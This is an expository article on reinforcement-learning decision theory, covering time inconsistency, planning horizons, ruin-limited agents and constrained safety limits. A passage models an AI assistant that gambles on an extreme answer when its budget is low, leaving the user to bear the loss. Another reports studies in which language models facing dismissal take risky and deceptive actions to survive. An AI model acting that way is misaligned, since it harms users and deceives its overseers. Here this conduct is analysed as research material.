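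The same example shows how an equilibrium can keep an agent from postponing an action forever. Without the entropy bonus, the first self prefers to stay once and then leave, which costs 5 by its own weights. By the same weights, the equilibrium costs 6. A naive agent plans at every step to leave on the next one but never does, which costs 101.

### Combining objectives with different time preferences

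An agent can also become inconsistent when it serves several objectives that are each consistent. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates this with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns 0.5, discounted at γ = 0.5, and a day of work earns 0.3, discounted at γ = 0.9. The agent adds the two returns.

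| Plan | Return from play | Return from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it plays again. It never starts work, so it ends up with 1.00, the lowest of the four totals.

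Foreseeing this doesn't help much. If later selves ignore the past, today's choice affects only today's reward, so each self gains 0.2 by playing. Playing forever is therefore the only equilibrium in which the selves ignore the past. They can sustain work if their policy depends on history, for example if a single day of play makes every later self play. Each self then gets 3.00 from working and 1.00 from playing.

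Pitis proves that the problem is general. The theorem asks for a combined preference that meets four conditions:

- **Expected utility.** The combined preference follows the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, as each objective does.
- **Dynamic consistency.** As in Pitis's earlier axioms, taking an action doesn't change how it ranks what can follow. The same holds for each objective.
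- **Pareto indifference.** If every objective is indifferent between two prospects, so is the combined preference.
- **Technical conditions.** The method works for any set of objectives, and every objective makes some difference.

No combined preference can meet all four if the objectives may have different discount factors and the ranking of future prospects ignores the past. With two objectives, the main steps of the argument are as follows:

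1. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, expected utility and Pareto indifference make the combined value a weighted sum of the individual values, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ plus a constant, with the same weights everywhere.
2. Dynamic consistency gives each objective a Bellman equation with its own discount factor, γ₁ or γ₂, and gives the combined preference one with a factor γ.
3. Take two continuations that are equally good for objective 1 but differ in value by D for objective 2. Before the action, the combined values differ by w₂γ₂D according to the weighted sum, and by γw₂D according to the combined Bellman equation. Therefore γ = γ₂.
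4. Swapping the two objectives gives γ = γ₁, so the two discount factors must be equal.

Letting the weights depend on history solves this problem. After each step, the agent multiplies the weight on each objective by that objective's discount factor. In the example, both weights start at 1. On the first day, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so the agent plays. On the second day, play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so it works. Work stays ahead every day after that, so the agent carries out the best plan.

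The combined reward is now *non-Markovian*, meaning that the reward for an action in a given state depends on what came before. To track this history, the agent needs only one extra number per objective. With constant discount factors, those numbers depend only on elapsed time, so the agent only needs to track time. The time-consistent Atari agent applies the same reweighting to its ten discount factors.

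Consistency has a drawback, because the agent must act at every later step on the preferences it had at the first. The less patient objective also loses almost all its influence over time. Pitis gives the example of a household robot that serves a couple, Alice and Bob, who may differ in patience. If Alice's discount factor were 0.95 and Bob's 0.9, equal weights at the start would become about 15 to 1 in Alice's favour after 50 steps.

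Pitis suggests two compromises that give up some consistency. The agent can reset the weights every N steps, which in the work example means one day of play in every N. Or it can use *historical discounting*, which moves the weights partway back towards current preferences at each step. A parameter η sets how much of the old weights the agent keeps, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

To test historical discounting, Pitis let the agent's preferences change over the first ten steps, until it valued play only as an occasional treat. At η = 1, the agent played once and then worked forever, never adapting to the change. Under its initial preferences, this plan is worth 3.200. At η = 0, the agent followed its current preferences at each step. It played for five steps before settling into playing every tenth step, a plan worth 2.635 under the initial preferences. At η = 0.9, it played once, worked for 14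 steps and then played every tenth step. This plan is worth 3.105 under the initial preferences, or 97% of the maximum, and still adapts to the later ones.

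## Planning horizons and behaviour close to ruin

An agent has no reason to save energy, money or a customer's patience beyond its planning horizon unless its plan gives them a value there, as with the can-collecting robot on the last step of its shift. The harm depends on whether the horizon is a set date, moves forward with the agent, or ends with an estimate of the value of what comes later.

### Three ways to end a plan

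Suppose a battery holds one unit of energy, which its operator can sell once. The prices on six successive days are 30, 40, 35, 45, 80 and 50, and the planner knows only the prices inside its horizon.

| Horizon | Sells on | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, ending after day 4 | Day 4 | 45 |
| Rolling, two days long | Day 2 | 40 |
| Rolling, two days long, with leftover energy valued at 60 | Day 5 | 80 |

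The planner with the fixed horizon picks the best of the first four prices. The planner with the plain rolling window sells on day 2 because the price is 40 that day and 35 the next, and the higher prices are still outside its window. The third planner looks no further ahead, but it values keeping the unit at 60, so it waits until the price reaches 80.

The figure of 60 is a *terminal value*, an amount the planner adds for the state in which a plan ends. It can be rough, since any value between 40 and 80 gives the same result here. At 100, however, the planner would never sell, much like Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which always waits for a slightly larger reward.

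### End effects

*On long-duration storage, weather uncertainty and limited foresight* (2025) explains that a power-system planner whose model has a last stage gains nothing by keeping energy beyond it, so it empties the store. The paper's remedy is a very large penalty if the final storage level differs from the initial one. This prevents the emptying, but a fixed target only roughly reflects what the energy would be worth later. *Multi-Day Stochastic Dispatch for Power Systems With Long-Duration Storage* (2026) uses a terminal value instead. Its planner minimises expected operating costs minus the expected value of the energy left in store, with separate values for each region and storage technology.

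*Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews models that plan national energy investment over several decades. It defines *end effects* as distortions that make a model's choices more short-sighted as it approaches the end of its horizon. A wind turbine costs more to build than a gas turbine but less to run. If the horizon ends ten years after construction, for example, the model includes the full cost of building the wind turbine but only ten years of fuel savings, so gas looks better than it is.

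Many modellers correct for this with a *salvage value*, a refund for the part of an asset's life that falls after the horizon. In one common formula, the refund is this fraction of the building cost:

1 − [(1 + d)ⁿ − 1] / [(1 + d)ᴸ − 1]

Here d is the discount rate, L is the asset's life in years and n is the number of those years inside the horizon. At a discount rate of 5%, a turbine with a 25-year life and ten years inside the horizon gets a refund of about 74% of its cost. This refund is a crude terminal value because it depends on the turbine's cost, not on what the turbine would save after the horizon. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues report that, in the few studies that checked, end effects persisted even with both discounting and salvage values.

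A higher discount rate also weakens end effects, because it gives less weight to costs and benefits near the end of the horizon. A cost of €1,000 in 2050 counts as €142 in 2010 at a rate of 5%, and as €22 at 10%. But a higher rate also changes the objective being optimised, and often delays investment in low-carbon technology in the models.

The most direct remedy is to plan past the period of interest. In operations research, the *decision horizon* is the shortest horizon at which end effects no longer change the first decision. For the can-collecting robot with a low battery and no discounting, it is two steps, because recharging becomes better than searching at that length.

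With a rolling window, the agent carries out only the first part of each plan before making a new one, so it never reaches the end of a plan, where the distortion is greatest. *Sufficient A Priori Conditions for the Linear Relaxation* (2025) notes that a longer window can therefore replace a required final storage level.

### Foresight from a short window

A one-step window can be enough if the terminal values are good. Suppose the can-collecting robot plans one step ahead and uses its state values at γ = 0.9 as terminal values, which are 18.35 for a high battery and 16.51 for a low one. Searching on a low battery is then worth 0.75 + 0.9 × (0.25 × 18.35 + 0.75 × 16.51) = 16.02. Recharging is worth 0.9 × 18.35 = 16.51, so the robot recharges.

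This calculation is the Bellman equation. With exact terminal values and a constant γ, planning over a window of any length leads to the same choices as planning over the whole future, so the agent also keeps to its plans. Approximate values may also lead to the same choices. For example, the robot recharges as long as it values a high battery at least 1.12 points above a low one, and the true difference is about 1.8.

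A longer window helps when the terminal values are wrong, because the plan multiplies any error in them by γⁿ after n steps. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to a *shield*, a program that checks a learned policy's actions and replaces the dangerous ones. Their shield simulates what would happen if the agent took the proposed action and then followed a simple backup policy, such as braking hard. If the backup policy could no longer bring the agent to safety, a planner looks for a better sequence of actions. It maximises

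R₀ + γR₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

and considers only plans that stay within reach of safety. Q is the learned policy's own estimate of the return from the last state and action in the plan. In one illustration, two routes around an obstacle earn the same reward inside the window, but one of them leads to a puddle just beyond it. The planner takes the dry route because Q is lower on the other side.

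Banerjee and colleagues proved that, with unlimited search and under mild conditions, the expected loss from the planner's substitute actions is at most of order γⁿ. For a patient agent, this bound falls slowly as the window lengthens. At γ = 0.99, going from one step to nine reduces γⁿ only from 0.99 to 0.91.

One experiment compared windows of 1, 5 and 9 steps on one of the study's hardest tasks, in which the agent had to pass through openings in two thick rotating walls to reach a goal. With a one-step window, the agent earned much less reward and triggered the shield much more often than with five steps. With nine steps it learned faster than with five, but both agents ended at the same level. This is likely because Q is inaccurate early in training, when extra steps of simulation help most. The computation needed for the search grows roughly exponentially with its depth, so a long window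 is not worth the extra computation once Q has become reliable.

On the same task, Banerjee and colleagues compared the five-step planner with a shield that could only fall back on braking. Over five runs, the braking shield intervened about 240 times per episode, and the average return was −0.9. With the planner, the shield intervened 24 times per episode, and the average return was 13.0. However, the planner needs an exact model of an environment with no randomness, which few real tasks provide.

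### When a longer window stops paying

Planning further ahead can worsen an agent's decisions if its forecasts are poor. In *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling*, de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues (2026) simulated batteries used to buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. The planner replanned every three hours over rolling windows of up to 36 hours, with no terminal value.

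With perfect forecasts, profit rises with the length of the planning window and then levels off, because a battery that can fill and empty within a few hours gains little from knowing next week's prices. With imperfect forecasts, profit can fall again as the window grows, because the planner treats every forecast as certain. It may pass up a good price now to wait for a predicted peak that does not occur.

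The table gives the results for real prices and forecasts from Estonia. In the day-ahead market, traders fix prices the day before delivery. The balancing market covers short-notice gaps between supply and demand, and its prices are much harder to forecast. Each loss compares revenue at the best window with the lowest revenue at any longer window.

| Hours to empty the battery | Best window, day-ahead | Loss beyond it | Best window, balancing | Loss beyond it |
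|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 hours | 0.2% | 4 hours | 6.4% |
| 2 | 7 hours | 9.0% | 4 hours | 78.7% |
| 4 | 10 hours | 5.4% | 5 hours | 43.7% |
| 6 | 18 hours | 1.0% | 5 hours | 34.6% |

Slower batteries need longer planning windows in the day-ahead market. In the balancing market, forecasts deteriorate so quickly that a window of four or five hours is best for every battery.

de-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues also generated artificial prices, so that they could change the forecast error and nothing else. For a four-hour battery in a simulated day-ahead market, the best window was 26 hours with almost perfect forecasts. It fell to 19 hours at a realistic level of error, 8 hours at three times that level and 5 hours at ten times.

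The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact figures. Each test covers two weeks with a single random set of forecast errors, and profit often changes little near the optimal window length. Where the optimum was 19 hours, for instance, a 14-hour window was almost as profitable. The simulations also leave out the balancing market's actual trading rules.

The trade-off is much the same as the one Jiang and colleagues found for an agent with an inaccurate model. A planner that gave less weight to unreliable forecasts should lose less from a long window.

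### An agent that stops when its budget reaches zero

When a run ends can also depend on what the agent does, as when a trader goes bankrupt. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that starts with a budget and has at most T steps. Each reward raises or lowers the budget, and the run ends when the budget reaches zero. The budget is a resource that the agent uses up, not a cost limit set by the designer. The agent maximises its total undiscounted reward.

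An agent with budget b can lose at most b, so a reward of R changes its total by max(−b, R). Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this *limited liability*, after the rule that shareholders of a failed company lose only what they invested. With k steps left, the best achievable value is

Vₖ(b) = max over a of { E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′ | b, a) Vₖ₋₁(b′) }

where the sum covers only budgets b′ above zero. The first term leaves out any loss greater than the budget, which favours risk. The second term counts later rewards only if the agent survives to collect them, which favours caution.

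The agent's rewards always add up to its final budget minus its starting budget, so it maximises its expected final budget. Because the budget cannot fall below zero, an agent close to zero can gain much more from a gamble than it can lose.

The main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If the budget reaches zero, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme one, which is very detailed and usually pleases the user but occasionally goes badly wrong.

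| Action | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Expected reward with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With an ample budget, the moderate answer has the higher expected value, 7 compared with 4.5 for the extreme answer. With a budget of 10 and one step left, the assistant loses 10 after a bad outcome, whether the user is dissatisfied or furious. The extreme answer is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 and the moderate one 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so the assistant gives the extreme answer. For a user who bears the full loss of 100, the expected value of this choice is still 4.5, compared with 7 for the moderate answer.

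This can happen even when the budget isn't tiny. On the last step, the assistant prefers the extreme answer whenever the budget is below 50, the point at which 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 equals 7.

### How the number of steps left changes the choice

Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that an agent with a large enough budget always takes the action with the highest expected reward. A budget is large enough if it covers the worst possible loss on every remaining step, so the agent can manage with less as the deadline approaches.

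An agent with a small budget and a short horizon gambles by picking the action with the highest upside, which is the expected reward from the good outcomes alone, however bad the others may be. The proof holds only if that action's upside exceeds the upside of every other action by more than a threshold that depends on the budget and on later rewards. On the last step there are no later rewards, so the threshold shrinks to zero as the budget does.

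With a small budget and a long horizon, the agent instead takes the action most likely to avoid ruin. The safe action must raise the chance of survival enough to make up for the reward it gives up. A longer horizon usually reduces the increase needed, because the agent then loses more future reward if it is ruined. This last argument is informal and assumes that an agent can recover from a low budget fairly quickly.

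In the assistant example, the risky, extreme answer is still optimal at low budgets with a horizon of 100 steps, but no longer with a horizon of 200. A rough calculation explains why the change comes so late. From a budget of 10, one successful extreme answer raises the budget to 20, while asking for more detail takes ten steps to get there. The nine steps saved are worth about 63 points, since the assistant can earn roughly 7 per step once its budget is comfortable. But the extreme answer also has a 5% chance of ending the conversation, which loses about 7 points for every remaining step. With T steps remaining, the expected loss equals the gain when 0.05 × 7 × T = 63, which gives T = 180.

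A hundred steps of foresight would therefore not be enough to make the assistant careful. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the extra horizon needed grows with the value of continuing and is longest where the safe action improves survival only slightly.

They treat horizon length as a source of misalignment in its own right, because a person may care about a longer period than the agent can plan for. A terminal value could make up some of the difference. Suppose the assistant has a budget of 10 and one step left, and the designer adds W points if the conversation is still going afterwards. Asking for more detail is then worth 1 + W, and the extreme answer is worth 9 + 0.95W, so the assistant asks for more detail when W is above 160.

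### Why a larger penalty may not deter the gamble

A heavier penalty for a ruinous outcome affects an agent only if its budget is larger than the old penalty. If the designer changes the penalty from −100 to −1,000, the extreme answer is still worth 9 to an assistant with a budget of 10, because the assistant can still lose only 10. For a user who bears the whole loss, the expected value falls from 4.5 to −40.5. If the assistant's budget is 200, doubling the penalty from −100 to −200 lowers the value of the extreme answer to the assistant from 4.5 to −0.5.

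Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that a large enough bonus on the outcomes of another action will make the agent choose it over the dangerous one, provided the two actions share no possible outcomes. Asking for more detail always leaves the user neutral, and the extreme answer never does, so with a budget of 10 and one step left, a bonus of more than 8 points for a neutral reaction is enough to stop the assistant from giving the extreme answer. This prevents the worst outcome, but the assistant then asks a question instead of giving the moderate answer, which is the best choice.

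If the assistant couldn't ask for more detail, a bonus for satisfied users would not help, because the moderate and extreme answers can both satisfy the user and the extreme one does so more often. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer could not rule out the extreme answer at low budgets in that case. In the one-step case, however, the designer could rule it out by raising the reward for a mildly dissatisfied user from −20 to above zero, since only the moderate answer can produce that outcome. This solution is unattractive because it rewards the assistant for disappointing users.

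The penalty fails because, in the model, the agent's reward and its resource are the same quantity. A designer who controls the training signal may be able to separate them by ending the run when the budget is gone but still deducting the full 100 points from the reward. The moderate answer is then best again on the last step, by 7 to 4.5. Limited liability is harder to avoid if the reward comes directly from an account balance that stops at zero.

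The model is also limited to a single resource and an agent that knows all the probabilities and optimises perfectly. A trained agent has to learn that ruin reduces its return only slightly, and it may not experience ruin often enough to learn this.

Penalising the agent for the full loss doesn't remove every problem with runs that can end early. *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* (Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues, 2026) tests a risk-averse agent in a grid world. The reward is 35 for reaching the goal and −35 for entering a red cell, and either one ends the run. Any other step gives a reward of −1. Runs last at most 35 steps, and the agent moves at random 8% of the time. Its objective subtracts a penalty for unpredictable variation in the reward at each step, measured over the runs still in progress.

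A mildly risk-averse agent takes a short route to the goal, but a very risk-averse one heads straight for a red cell, because ending the run at once removes the uncertainty. Wandering at a safe distance for the whole run would still lose about 35 points and carry some risk of an accident. Cacciamani and colleagues consider the very risk-averse agent's behaviour reasonable given the objective, but a designer who added risk aversion to keep the agent out of the red cells would instead make it enter one.

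### Language models with a dollar left

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested five language models on a small gambling game. The player starts with $1 and chooses a silver or gold coin each round. The silver coin always pays $1, and the gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game ends if the player runs out of money.

In a three-round game, working backwards gives an expected final budget of $6.88 for starting with gold and $6.50 for starting with silver. In a ten-round game, starting with silver is better, with an expected final budget of $11 compared with $10 for gold. The table shows each model's first-round choice.

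| Models | Three rounds, time to think | Three rounds, quick answer | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reason before answering | Gold | Silver | Silver |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not | Silver | Not reported | Silver |

Consistent with the theory, the models gambled only when the horizon was short and they had time to work out that gambling was the better choice. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as an illustration and leave a proper experiment to later work.

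The models' written answers further weaken the evidence. In the three-round game, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct values, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose gold without calculating the value of either plan. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the right choice but subtracted the full $10 loss from a player who had only $1, so it wasn't applying limited liability. The rules are also ambiguous. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both described a player who loses the first gold flip as having −$9. If the player owes that debt, silver is also the right choice in the three-round game, and these two models did not make a mistake.

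A larger experiment with newer models found mostly cautious play. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, play no-limit Texas Hold'em. They recorded how often each model entered a hand and how often it raised in the first round of betting. Most models played more cautiously when one player had a smaller stack. Most also entered fewer hands when the larger of the two forced bets rose from 10 to 200 chips while starting stacks stayed at 1,000, although Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed.

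The survival model predicts caution with a small stack if many hands are left to play. But Rong and colleagues varied the stakes and the stack, not the time remaining. A test for last-minute gambling would need to give a model the same small stack with only one or two hands to go.

Other experiments put language models under broader survival pressure. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) uses 1,000 test cases involving threats such as dismissal, and reports that models may take risky and deceptive actions to avoid them. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents in a simulated world needed energy to stay alive, and some were told to fetch treasure from beyond a poisonous area. The danger changed how reliably they carried out this task. Adding one sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game also changed their survival behaviour markedly,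 though the size of the change varied by model. A model's caution in such tests may therefore depend on whether it treats the danger as real, as well as on its budget and remaining time.

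## Constraints and harm that is delayed or accumulates

The examples of the can-collecting robot and the AI assistant show that a penalty may not deter an agent. A constraint applies regardless of the reward, but how well it works depends on how it counts harm that arrives late or builds up in small amounts.

### Constrained MDPs and penalty weights

A constrained MDP gives every step a cost c as well as a reward r, and sets a limit d on the cost. In its most common form, the agent looks for the policy that maximises

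E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γ_cᵗ cₜ] ≤ d.

The cost could be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and its discount factor γ_c may differ from γ. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says this form of constraint is popular because it resembles the expected return, so an agent can estimate expected cost much as it estimates value.

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied it to sepsis in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*. They rewarded improvement in the patient's condition and set limits on low blood oxygen and low urine output. On recorded patient data, a policy trained with these limits led to fewer unsafe states than the clinicians' treatment, while a similar policy trained without them led to more unsafe states than the clinicians' treatment.

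The usual way to solve a constrained MDP turns the limit back into a penalty, but lets the training process set its size:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over policies of [ J_r − λ(J_c − d) ]

Here J_r is the expected return, J_c is the expected cost and λ is the penalty weight. The agent trains on the reward r − λc. The weight rises while the measured cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it, but never drops below zero.

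Suppose a delivery robot picks a route for each parcel. The fast route earns 2 points with a 5% chance of a collision, the slow route earns 1 point with a 1% chance, and the designer allows a 2% chance on average. With a penalty of λ per collision, the fast route is worth 2 − 0.05λ and the slow one 1 − 0.01λ, so the robot switches at λ = 25. It always takes the fast route when λ is below 25, which breaks the limit and pushes λ up, and always takes the slow route when λ is above 25, which lets λ drift down again.

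The fast route's collision rate is three percentage points above the limit and the slow route's is one point below it, so λ rises three times as fast as it falls. The robot therefore spends a quarter of its training on the fast route, and its average collision rate over training is 2%, as required. But whenever training stops, the robot's policy is to always go fast or always go slowly. The best policy within the limit picks the fast route at random one time in four and earns 1.25 points per parcel. No fixed penalty makes this mixture score higher than every other policy, because at λ = 25 all mixtures score the same.

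In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) compared several methods on two simulated tasks in which the path to follow was designed to leave the safe region. In one, a vehicle had to stay in its lane, and in the other, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) had to stay below a ceiling. They trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 test episodes per trained policy.

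| Method | Safe episodes, vehicle | Safe episodes, quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Low fixed penalty | 1.8% | 47.3% |
| High fixed penalty | 100% | 99.9% |
| Penalty weight adjusted in training | 30.0% | 58.6% |
| Limit built into each policy update | 64.2% | 70.0% |
| Yun and colleagues' filter on every action | 100% | 100% |

With the high fixed penalty, the agent was safe but cautious. Its typical sideways error in the lane was 1.11 metres, compared with 0.53 metres with the filter. Adjusting the weight was much less safe, even though it is the standard method for constrained MDPs.

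Delay makes the choice of weight harder. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, train a classifier to predict the chance that an action will lead to an unsafe state, and penalise each step by λ times that chance, so the penalty starts before the harm. They then ask how large λ must be for every safe run to beat every run that ends in an unsafe state. Suppose an unsafe run lasts H steps and its predicted risk passes a threshold η at step T. Then it is enough that

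λ > (1 − γᴴ)(r_max − r_min) / [ηγᵀ(1 − γᴴ⁻ᵀ)].

A penalty at step T is discounted by γᵀ. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and a predicted risk that passes 0.5 halfway through the run, the penalty weight λ must exceed 5.3 for a run of 100 steps and 306 for a run of 1,000. This is a worst-case condition, so a smaller weight may be enough, but a weight tuned on short runs may be far too small for long ones.

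### What four kinds of limit miss

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes limits on a whole run from limits on each step. A limit on a whole run can cap the expected cost, discounted or not, or the probability of a bad outcome. The table compares four patterns of harm over 1,000 steps, with γ_c = 0.99 and a cost of 1 for each violation.

| Pattern of harm | Expected discounted cost | Expected total cost | Highest chance at any one step | Chance of any violation |
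|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certain violation 500 steps from now | 0.007 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| A separate 0.1% chance at every step | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1% | 63% |
| One run in 1,000 has a violation at every step, the rest have none | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| A 10% chance at the first step only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% |

All four patterns satisfy a limit of 0.1 on discounted cost. The certain violation even looks the safest, because a harm 500 steps away keeps only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, of its weight. In the second row, the discounted cost is 0.001 times the effective horizon of 100, or 0.1, and the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a violation is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

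Expected total cost gives late harm its full weight, but it is the same for the first three patterns, even though their chance of any violation ranges from 0.1% to 100%. A 1% limit on the chance of a violation at each step rules out the certain violation but allows the 0.1% risk per step that adds up to 63% over the run. A 10% cap on the chance of any violation during the run rules out both, but it treats a run with one violation the same as a run with 1,000.

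A limit on each step can also fail to prevent harm that accumulates from individually acceptable amounts. If a patient may receive up to 2 units of a drug per step, a policy that gives 1 unit on each of 1,000 steps never breaks the limit. The designer can fix this by including the total dose so far in the state and limiting that total at every step.

These limits can be combined. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that must avoid collisions at every moment but needs a battery reserve only over the mission as a whole.

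### Turning a cap on probability into a cost limit

Algorithms for constrained MDPs need a cost that adds up over steps, so researchers often replace a cap on the chance of any violation with a limit on expected cost. Without discounting, this is safe because the chance of at least one violation can't exceed the expected number of violations. Keeping the expected number below 0.1 keeps the chance below 10%. But the replacement can be much stricter than necessary. It rejects the third pattern in the table, where only one run in 1,000 has any violations.

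Discounting weakens guarantees that limit the chance of a safety violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a cap of δ on the chance of any violation up to step T. Its method counts 1 for each unsafe step, subtracts δ/(T + 1) from every step, and requires the expected discounted sum to be at most zero. With a discount factor of γ = 1, the cap holds exactly. When γ is below 1, the chance of a violation can exceed δ by an amount of order δT(1−γ). For δ = 10%, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, this excess is of order 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the chance of a violation.

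Lowering the limit on the discounted number of violations to δγᵀ keeps the undiscounted number below δ, because every step up to T has a weight of at least γᵀ. Over long runs, this requires extreme caution. In the same example, an agent with a constant risk could accept only about a one in 23 million chance of a violation per step, compared with one in 10,000 if the limit were undiscounted.

Yan and colleagues argue that if γ is close enough to 1, a discounted limit is a conservative substitute for an undiscounted one over a bounded horizon H. Their proof relies on costs after the horizon to offset the weight that discounting removes before it. A policy whose only risk falls at the horizon has no such later costs, and its risk can reach 1/γᴴ times the limit. At γ = 0.99, the risk could exceed the limit by 22% over 20 steps, which may be tolerable, but over 500 steps it could be 152 times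 the limit. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) similarly tightens the cost limit enough to keep the system safe with the required probability up to a chosen time.

### Discounting reward but not risk

A designer may want to discount reward without discounting danger. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) defines risk as the probability of ever entering an error state, such as an explosion in a chemical plant, which ends the run. If the agent receives a penalty of 1 when this happens and 0 otherwise, the expected undiscounted sum of penalties equals the risk, because the penalty occurs at most once. The expected discounted sum is never larger than the risk, and it is much smaller when errors come late.

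Their algorithm maximises ξV − ρ, where V is the discounted value, ρ is the risk and ξ is the weight on value. It starts at ξ = 0, which gives the lowest-risk policy and shows whether any policy can meet the limit. It then raises ξ in small steps until the risk from some starting state exceeds the limit.

For a fixed ξ, Geibel and Wysotzki can guarantee that learning converges only if value and risk have the same discount factor. Otherwise the relative weight of reward and danger changes with time, as in Pitis's example of work and play, and there may be no stable optimum among policies that ignore time. They therefore have the agent learn from discounted risk, but use the undiscounted risk to decide how far to raise ξ. This amounts to penalizing an error by 1/ξ and setting the size of the penalty according to the true risk of the resulting policy.

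They tested the method on a six-by-six grid with error states along two edges. One goal was next to the error states and the other was in the far corner. Moves went astray 21% of the time, γ was 0.9 and the risk limit was 13%. The policy with the highest value averaged 0.46 but exceeded the risk limit when the agent started from two of the cells. The safest policy averaged 0.442, partly because it sometimes sent the agent to the more distant goal. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with an intermediate policy that met the limit from every cell outside the error states. Learning from discounted risk produced the same policy.

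The method is a heuristic and may not find the best policy within the limit. In the grid, safety reduced the reward only slightly, so the test provides little evidence about problems where safety and reward conflict sharply.

### Limits at every step and over the whole run

A limit on expected cost allows low-cost steps to offset a high-cost one. Suppose the limit is an average of 0.2 per step. Nine steps at a cost of 0.1 and one at 1.0 add up to 1.9, which is under the ten-step limit of 2. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, therefore count only the amount by which each step exceeds the limit. The nine low-cost steps then count as zero and the high-cost one as 0.8.

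An agent that must never enter an unsafe state also has to avoid states from which it can't be sure of escaping one. Xiong and colleagues find these by working backwards:

1. Start with the states whose cost is above the limit.
2. Add every state in which each available action has some chance of leading to a state already on the list.
3. Repeat for each earlier step of the episode.

In the remaining states, the agent may take only actions that can't lead to a listed state. This is how a car learns to brake well before an obstacle. The rule treats likely and very unlikely accidents the same, so if every action carries a 0.1% chance of harm, no policy satisfies it.

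Xiong and colleagues' algorithm starts with no information about which states are unsafe. It treats every state as safe until it has evidence otherwise and updates its list of unsafe states after each episode, so some violations during learning are unavoidable. They proved that, with high probability, the total violation grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. A hundred times as many steps produce about ten times as much violation, so the average per step falls to about a tenth. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by a clear margin, the total eventually almost stops growing. The guarantee assumes a finite number of states and a starting state from which a safe policy exists.

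*Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) also requires safety during learning. The agent is told only whether an action was safe or unsafe, as it might be by a human supervisor. An instantaneous limit requires the present action to be safe with probability at least 1−δ, whereas a long-term limit requires that, with the same probability, every action from now until the end of the episode is safe. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall may have broken no rule so far, but no action can prevent a crash.

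The long-term limit is far stricter. An agent with the same risk of a violation at every step must keep that risk to about one in 9,500 to have a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation.

Wachi and colleagues guarantee with high probability that the agent stays within the long-term limit, in environments that are random and initially unknown. The guarantee depends on the assumptions that a known set of features predicts safety, that similar situations are similarly safe, and that the designer can supply a conservative policy that changes the state only slowly, such as driving at low speed. The agent estimates future safety pessimistically, and more pessimistically the further it departs from that policy.

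### When discounting leaves safety intact

Discounting doesn't always hide danger. Yun and colleagues train a backup policy to bring a system into a small region where a simple controller can keep it safe indefinitely. In their deterministic setting, the discounted *safe-arrival value* is βᴺ if the policy reaches this region safely after N steps and 0 if it fails, where β is the discount factor.

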